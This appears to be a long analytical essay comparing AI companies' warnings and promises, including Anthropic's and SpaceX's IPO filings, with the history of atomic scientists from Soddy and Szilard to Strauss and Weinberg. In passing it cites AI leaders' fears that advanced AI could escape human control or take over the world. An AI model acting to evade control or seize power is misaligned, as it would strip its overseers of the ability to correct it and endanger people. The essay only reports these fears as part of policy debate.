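If Mills is right that Anthropic went further than any company before it, SpaceX's prospectus contained no comparable warning about humanity. SpaceX had owned xAI for months by then, and Musk had put the chance of annihilation by AI at 20% on Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2025. His shareholders would then have been told less about the danger than Rogan's listeners. That looks like a more serious omission than anything in Anthropic's document, though AI is a smaller part of SpaceX's business, which also includes rockets and satellite internet. Musk may have changed his mind in the sixteen months between the podcast and the share sale, but he hasn't said so, and in September 2026 he agreed with Amodei.

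SpaceX's example also shows that the law doesn't fully explain Anthropic's warning. Both companies faced the same rules and build the same kind of technology, but only Anthropic seems to have thought it had to mention the end of humanity.

OpenAI filed its own draft prospectus confidentially in June, so the public can't yet compare what it told regulators with Altman's speeches. In September, Altman said the company would not go public in 2026, citing safety. Saini and Wang report that it is generally expected to list by early 2027. When the prospectus is published, readers can check whether it includes the fear of losing control that Altman described to the Security Council.

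### When companies disagree about jobs

In May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took different public positions on how AI would affect jobs. Their leaders had differed somewhat for at least a year. In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. A few weeks later, Altman also predicted that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but he stressed that the world would become rich enough to afford new ways of helping people.

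A disagreement between leaders of the two companies doesn't make either leader inconsistent, though someone who hears both might feel that "the AI industry" says whatever suits it, promising prosperity one day and mass unemployment the next. Their disagreement is some evidence against the idea that AI companies have agreed on a common script. The same applies to people within a company. Hubinger's estimate is not Amodei's, and when the Anthropic investor Byron Deeter told CNBC in September that people were "just reacting to a draft", he was not withdrawing the company's warnings on its behalf.

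Anthropic's IPO filing told investors to expect economic disruption like that from earlier technologies but "greater in magnitude", and mentioned a $200 million commitment to study the effects with governments, according to a passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is milder than Amodei's warning about losing half of all entry-level office jobs. The two statements are seventeen months apart and don't conflict, since losing half of those jobs would be a disruption of greater magnitude. But an investor who read only the prospectus would have little idea how large a disruption Amodei had in mind.

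## Atomic scientists who warned of war and promised plenty

Atomic scientists warned that nuclear energy could wreck civilization and promised that it could end poverty. Their predictions are the closest precedent for what AI leaders say, and people can now compare both with more than eighty years of events.

### Soddy, Wells and Szilard

Frederick Soddy, a British chemist, helped show that radioactive elements release energy as they turn into other elements. At the end of *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909), he imagined a forgotten race that had learned to control this process. They could have transformed deserts, thawed the poles and made the world "one smiling Garden of Eden". Then, "by a single mistake", they might have lost their mastery of nature and sent the world back to the beginning. Soddy wondered whether the legend of the Fall of Man was a memory of this disaster.

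He described both plenty and ruin in the same paragraph, but he placed the ruin in an imaginary past. When he turned to the real future a page later, he wrote only of hope, because he thought human ignorance was the only limit on the supply of energy. He admitted that control of it was "no doubt, far off".

H. G. Wells turned Soddy's idea into a novel, *The World Set Free* (1914), and dedicated it to Soddy's book. A professor in Edinburgh paraphrases the passage about Eden but leaves out the mistake, and a boy in the audience is so enraptured that he climbs a hill to be alone with the idea. The mistake comes later in the plot. A chemist named Holsten learns to release atomic energy in 1933 and feels like an imbecile who has given "a box full of loaded revolvers" to a nursery. He considers keeping the discovery secret, but reasons that if he burned his papers, someone else would make the same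 discovery within twenty years. AI leaders now make much the same argument about their rivals.

In the novel, atomic engines arrive in 1953 and make power extremely cheap. Companies that hold the patents pay dividends of 500% or 600%, while millions of miners and steelworkers lose their jobs. People go hungry in the middle of what Wells calls "an incalculable abundance", because nobody has a scheme for sharing it. War follows in 1956, with atomic bombs that keep exploding for weeks. Everyone gets enough only after the bombs have destroyed great cities and a council has set up a world government. By then less than 1% of the population grows all the food, and most people are artists.

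In this forecast, the same world gets both the catastrophe and the abundance, rather than one or the other. The engines are as good before the war as after it, so the difference comes from how people govern themselves, not from technology.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in Berlin in about 1932. In September 1933 he saw a newspaper report that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed large-scale atomic power as "moonshine". By his own account, Szilard was waiting at a London traffic light soon afterwards when he realized how it might work. If a neutron could split an atom that then released two neutrons, those could split two more atoms, and so on. Historians dispute some details of the story. He applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, because he knew from reading Wells what a chain reaction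 would mean.

Rutherford's remark was about power, but if nobody could release atomic energy on a large scale, atomic bombs would be impossible too. His position was roughly that of people who now think AI is too weak to bring either catastrophe or abundance. He knew far more nuclear physics than Szilard did, but he was proved wrong within a decade, when Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942.

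Fermi at first doubted that a chain reaction was likely. Szilard recalls in his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, that when he heard in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split, everything Wells had predicted "appeared suddenly real to me". He asked a colleague, Isidor Rabi, to tell Fermi that they should keep the matter secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, he said a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it".

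Fermi's 10% was the chance that the physics would work, not a p(doom). But the exchange shows how two people can agree on a probability and still disagree about what to do. Szilard thought he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. To Fermi this meant playing down an unlikely event, and to Szilard it meant assuming the event would happen and taking precautions.

Szilard failed to keep the key experiments secret, partly because a team in Paris published first. That summer he drafted the letter that alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb, and Albert Einstein signed it. Although Szilard feared the weapon more than almost anyone, he did as much as anyone to start American work on it because he thought Germany might build one.

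### What the builders wrote in secret

That reason had gone by the spring of 1945. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left the bomb project at Los Alamos late in 1944, after hearing that Germany had given up on building a bomb. He is the only scientist known to have quit the project on those grounds. The others had reasons to stay, since the war with Japan continued and many hoped the bomb would end it. But they had started because of a rival, and nearly all of them continued when they no longer had one. An AI leader who says he builds only because others would is implying that he would stop if they did. The record of 1945 is a reason to doubt such claims, even sincere ones.

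Some of those who stayed tried to influence how the government used the weapon. On 11 June, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory wrote to the government in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), proposing that the United States first demonstrate the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island. Ten days earlier, an official committee had concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017).

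They expected a nuclear arms race to begin "not later than the morning after" the first demonstration unless nations agreed on control. They thought other countries might need three or four years to catch up with America. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, just over four years later. They also warned that having more bombs than an enemy would not make the country safe, because an enemy who felt outgunned would be tempted to strike first.

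The scientists' promise was much smaller than their warning. They wrote that if the world first made the use of nuclear weapons impossible, the plants and materials could be used to produce power, carry out large engineering works and make radioactive materials.

Franck and colleagues also explained which benefits people might have to give up for safety. The simplest way to control the weapon was to ration uranium ore, so that no country had enough to make bombs. This would also rule out nuclear power. They still thought it would preserve the "main benefits" of the science, which they expected to come from radioactive materials in industry and research. A second method would allow unlimited production but track every pound of uranium, and they pointed out that it needed more trust between nations. AI leaders rarely compare options this way. Altman and Brockman's proposal to limit superintelligence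 comes closest, but they haven't said which of the promised benefits would have to wait.

The report is good evidence of sincerity because it was secret. It couldn't impress the public or raise money, and it annoyed its authors' employers. Military censors inked out parts of it. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, treats it as part of the prehistory of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the report, helped found the magazine that December.

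### Fear and hope after Hiroshima

After the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the scientists could speak in public. Smith (1965) recounts in *A peril and a hope* that they formed a federation and stressed that nobody could keep a monopoly on the bomb, that there was no effective defense against it, and that an arms race would probably destroy civilization. Their best-known book, *One World or None* (1946), included essays by Einstein, Szilard and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos. Most of the book was about danger, but the physicist Gale Young contributed a chapter on atomic power.

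Individuals differed a good deal in how they combined the two messages.

| Speaker | Occasion | Warning | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein, physicist | *Atlantic Monthly*, November 1945 | Atomic energy is "a menace" for the present | He doesn't foresee "a great boon for a long time" |
| Robert Hutchins, head of the University of Chicago | Broadcasts and articles from August 1945 | The fear of destruction may be "the good news of damnation" if it produces a world community | Heat and power will be so cheap that their cost hardly matters |
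| Philip Morrison, physicist | *One World or None*, 1946 | Imagines a single bomb killing hundreds of thousands of New Yorkers | None in his essay |
| David Dietz, science journalist | Newspaper articles and a book, 1945 | Not his main subject | A car will run for a year on a pellet the size of a vitamin pill |
| Bernard Baruch, American delegate | United Nations, June 1946 | The world must choose "between the quick and the dead" | Behind the danger lies a hope of "salvation" |

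The wildest promises came mostly from journalists and administrators. Physicists tended to be more careful, and some pointed out that an atomic car would need many tons of shielding to protect its driver. In AI, by contrast, Altman and Amodei make some of the largest promises themselves.

Paul Boyer's *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985) is the standard history of how Americans reacted to the atomic bomb. Kirkus Reviews observed that it records almost every possible response, from forecasts of atomic cars to fears for the whole human race. Boyer argued that dreams of atomic plenty were partly a comfort, because people who had just learned that a bomb could destroy their city wanted to hear that some good would come of it. He also thought the scientists' use of fear had backfired. They hoped it would build support for international control, but many frightened citizens preferred to have more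 bombs than the Russians. AI leaders who hope their warnings will produce a treaty can't assume that alarm will push governments toward one.

In *Nuclear Fear* (1988), the historian Spencer Weart found that stories of destruction and rebirth surrounded radioactivity decades before anyone split a uranium atom. Soddy, for example, compared radium to the philosopher's stone, which legend said could change metals and prolong life. He was also right that atoms hold a vast store of energy, so such claims can be true even if, as a critic of AI might conclude, people attach the same old myth to every new technology.

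The most serious attempt to connect peaceful use with control came in March 1946, with *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). It is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, the senior State Department official who led the committee it was written for, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency and chaired the board that wrote it. The board thought inspectors alone would fail, so it proposed that an international authority own the dangerous materials and plants, and release small amounts of material for peaceful work. If any country then built its own plant to make bomb material, that would be a clear warning.

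In this plan, the benefits of atomic energy helped to make the world safer. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues that a purely policing agency would struggle to recruit good people, but one that also developed a new industry could attract them, as the airlines had. It also answers the objection that America would give up its lead, saying that the American monopoly would disappear anyway and that control would only speed this up.

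Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June, adding penalties that no country could veto. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, wanted the United States to give up its weapons first, and blocked the plan.

### Atoms for Peace and electricity "too cheap to meter"

In 1945, Franck's committee had promised benefits once the world controlled the weapon. The world never did, but the promises grew anyway.

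On 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower warned of nuclear war and promised abundance in the same speech to the United Nations, known as "Atoms for Peace". He described hydrogen weapons with the force of millions of tons of TNT and said they could destroy civilization. He then proposed that governments give uranium to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and "abundant electrical energy in the power-starved areas of the world". He hoped these contributions would shrink weapons stockpiles, but under his plan peaceful use no longer had to wait until the weapons were under control. The American arsenal grew from just over 1,000 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960.

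Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear program, promised far more. On 16 September 1954 he told science writers in New York that their children would probably have electricity "too cheap to meter". He also expected people to know of famine only from history books, and to live much longer as doctors learned what causes aging. Amodei's list seventy years later is similar, apart from the electricity.

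Strauss did not mean that power would be free. On television a few days later, he compared it to water, which many American households then paid for at a flat rate. Defenders have suggested that he was thinking of fusion, which the commission was studying in secret, but Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found no evidence of this in Strauss's papers. Many engineers at the time hoped only that nuclear plants would match the cost of coal. That March, Strauss had also told reporters that a hydrogen bomb could destroy any city, including New York.

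Nuclear power became a useful, ordinary source of electricity. Its share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17% in the mid-1990s and has since fallen to about 9%. France gets roughly two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, and customers there still pay according to how much they use. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia came into service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They cost some $35 billion, against an original estimate of about $14 billion.

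Uranium is cheap for the energy it contains, but Strauss overlooked the cost of the reactor. If Vogtle's two new units run 90% of the time for 40 years, they will produce about 700 billion kilowatt-hours. At $35 billion, the units would cost 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Interest, staff and the wires to people's homes would add to that, and all of these costs would remain even if the fuel were free.

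Strauss was right about the power of the technology, but his promise failed because of construction costs, delays and competition from coal and gas. AI could likewise become as intelligent as Amodei expects and still not produce abundance on his timetable. Anyone who argues that AI leaders must be right about the benefits because they are right about the power should explain why the same argument failed for Strauss.

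Public fear also played a part, though historians disagree about how large. *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, a Scientific American guest post, argues that Cold War fear of the bomb shaped public dread of nuclear power. If that's right, the scientists' warnings made their promise of plentiful energy harder to keep. Coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, so some of the fear was probably misplaced. Amodei and Altman face the same difficulty, since people they frighten about superintelligence may also refuse AI that could diagnose their illnesses.

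Some of the warnings were as overconfident as Strauss's promise. In December 1960, the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told American scientists it was certain that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years at most, by accident or in anger. No nuclear bomb has killed anyone in war since 1945. That record doesn't show that the danger was small, since even with a 1% chance of nuclear war every year since the first Soviet test, the world would have had about a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without one (0.99⁷⁷). But for over eighty years the outcome has been somewhere between ruin and plenty, so the forecaster from earlier sections, who gave an ordinary future only a 15% chance, would so far have done badly with a similar forecast about the atom.

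### Lilienthal and Weinberg look back

Lilienthal was the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, from 1947 to 1950. In *Change, Hope, and the Bomb* (1963), he rejected much of what he had once believed. He wrote that the peaceful atom had become a minor part of the old world rather than the start of a new one. He thought the high hopes came from a conviction, which he had fully shared and tried to spread, that the discovery behind so terrible a weapon "simply had to have an important peaceful use". He also gave up the idea that a single grand plan could remove the danger, although his own 1946 plan had been the most famous example, and now preferred a series of smaller steps.

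This is an unusually clear change of mind, because Lilienthal named the old belief, admitted that he had promoted it, and attributed the change to what had happened since. He had been out of office for thirteen years, so he wasn't defending a policy. In 1980 he published a book calling for a new start for nuclear power with safer reactors, so he hadn't rejected it for good.

If Lilienthal is right about himself, horror at the weapon made him overestimate what reactors could do, which should worry anyone who promises abundance from a dangerous technology. An AI leader who fears that he is helping to build something terrible has a similar motive for believing that it will cure cancer. But Amodei, unlike Lilienthal, gave reasons for his medical forecast that readers can check without knowing anything about his feelings.

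Edward Teller, who had led the campaign for the hydrogen bomb, had fewer regrets. *The Legacy of Hiroshima* (Teller and Brown, 1962) includes a chapter called "How to Be an Optimist in the Nuclear Age". Teller wanted to use nuclear explosions for engineering and had promoted a plan to blast out a harbor in Alaska.

Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory and an early designer of reactors, remained both hopeful and fearful about nuclear energy. In an article in *Science* in July 1972, he wrote that nuclear people had made "a Faustian bargain with society". They offered an inexhaustible source of energy, but society would have to guard reactors and radioactive waste more carefully, and for longer, than its institutions had ever managed. Weinberg thought the bargain was worth making, but he said the choice belonged to society and that nuclear people could take part in it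 but not dictate it.

Weinberg warned of accidents and waste, a smaller danger than the extinction AI leaders describe. Still, he combined warning and promise better than most of them do. He stated the benefit and the burden in one passage, said who would have to bear that burden, and didn't treat his own willingness as everyone's consent. He also suffered for speaking frankly about safety, losing his post the following year after clashing with officials in Washington over how safe reactors needed to be.

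### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

By the time most atomic scientists warned the public, two bombs had killed well over 100,000 people. Listeners could doubt the scientists' remedies, but not the weapon. Altman and Amodei are warning about systems that nobody has built yet, and the attack on Hugging Face killed nobody. People therefore have to rely more on these leaders' judgment, which makes it more reasonable to ask about their motives. Szilard had no more evidence than this in 1934, though, and he was right. (People remember Szilard because he was right, and have mostly forgotten the inventors who promised death rays in the same years.)

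The atomic scientists also had less to gain than AI leaders do. None of the seven who wrote the Franck Report owned a company that sold bombs or reactors. They had some stake, because fear of the Soviet Union later brought physics a great deal of military money, but their personal fortunes didn't depend on how powerful the public thought the atom was. The case for suspecting self-interest is much stronger with a chief executive who is preparing to sell shares.

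But owning the company also lets AI leaders delay the work, which the scientists could not do. In October 1949, a committee of government advisers under Oppenheimer recommended against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Three months later, President Truman ordered work on it to go ahead. In 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission under Strauss took away Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly because of that advice. Franck and Oppenheimer could do little but write reports or resign. Amodei needed nobody's permission to postpone a training run, and Musk could delay xAI's next model. AI leaders' actions are therefore better evidence of their beliefs than the scientists' actions were, and AI leaders have less excuse for doing nothing.

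Reactors and bombs are also fairly easy to tell apart. Most power reactors run on uranium in which 3% to 5% of the atoms are the kind that splits easily, while a uranium bomb usually needs about 90%. A power reactor can't explode like a bomb, and inspectors can weigh the uranium. The separation isn't complete, as India showed in 1974, when its first nuclear test used plutonium made in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. But many countries run nuclear power stations without having nuclear weapons.

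The AI system that Amodei hopes will cure diseases is also the one he fears might take over the world, and inspectors can't measure its intentions. Advanced chips are perhaps the closest equivalent to uranium ore, because they are scarce and countable. Rationing them would resemble the simplest plan in the Franck Report and share its drawback, since hospitals and weapons programs can use the same chips. In a January 2025 interview that Pillay quotes, Zuckerberg instead said that the best protection is to make AI "pretty equally distributed". Lilienthal's board wanted the opposite for uranium. Spreading a technology widely protects people from a single tyrant, but not from a weapon that any one owner could use.

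### How AI leaders use the comparison

AI leaders often compare themselves with the builders of the bomb, though the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" in the headline of Pillay's article comes from Max Tegmark, one of their critics. He was referring to the scene in the film *Oppenheimer* where soldiers drive the finished bombs away from the scientists, and he believes some chief executives are starting to feel they are losing control too. Hassabis said in February 2025 that the people leading the technology carry "probably too much" responsibility.

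Altman uses the comparison partly to suggest that AI was bound to come. In a March 2023 *New York Times* profile, he likened OpenAI's ambitions to the Manhattan Project and paraphrased Oppenheimer as saying that technology happens because it is possible. He seems to have had in mind Oppenheimer's remark that "the deep things in science" are "found because it was possible to find them". That remark is about discoveries, such as the fact that uranium can split. Building the bomb also took around $2 billion, more than 100,000 workers, and a government's decision to pay for them.

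Altman also revived Strauss's promise in *The Gentle Singularity*, where he wrote that "intelligence too cheap to meter" was well within grasp. He may be right, since the price of using a model of a given quality has fallen very quickly. But a hospital with cheap intelligence would still have to pay for nurses, buildings and clinical trials, just as Georgia had to pay for concrete even though uranium was cheap.

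Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons more than to nuclear power. In January 2026 he compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison is a strong argument for export controls, but it is hard to reconcile with his own company's sale of AI to millions of customers. It holds only if the chips would give China something far more dangerous than the AI products already on sale, as Amodei believes they would.

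When they discuss control, the leaders mostly take the later institutions as models. In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Pillay reports that Hassabis has called for new bodies modelled on institutions such as CERN, the European physics laboratory. The atomic agency was founded in 1957 and grew out of Eisenhower's speech, after the plan for international ownership had failed. It promotes nuclear power and checks that countries without nuclear weapons aren't secretly making them. It doesn't own the world's uranium, and it has never stopped the nuclear powers from adding to their arsenals. Lilienthal's board had proposed an authority that would run the dangerous plants itself. An equivalent for AI would take the most powerful models away from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and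 xAI.
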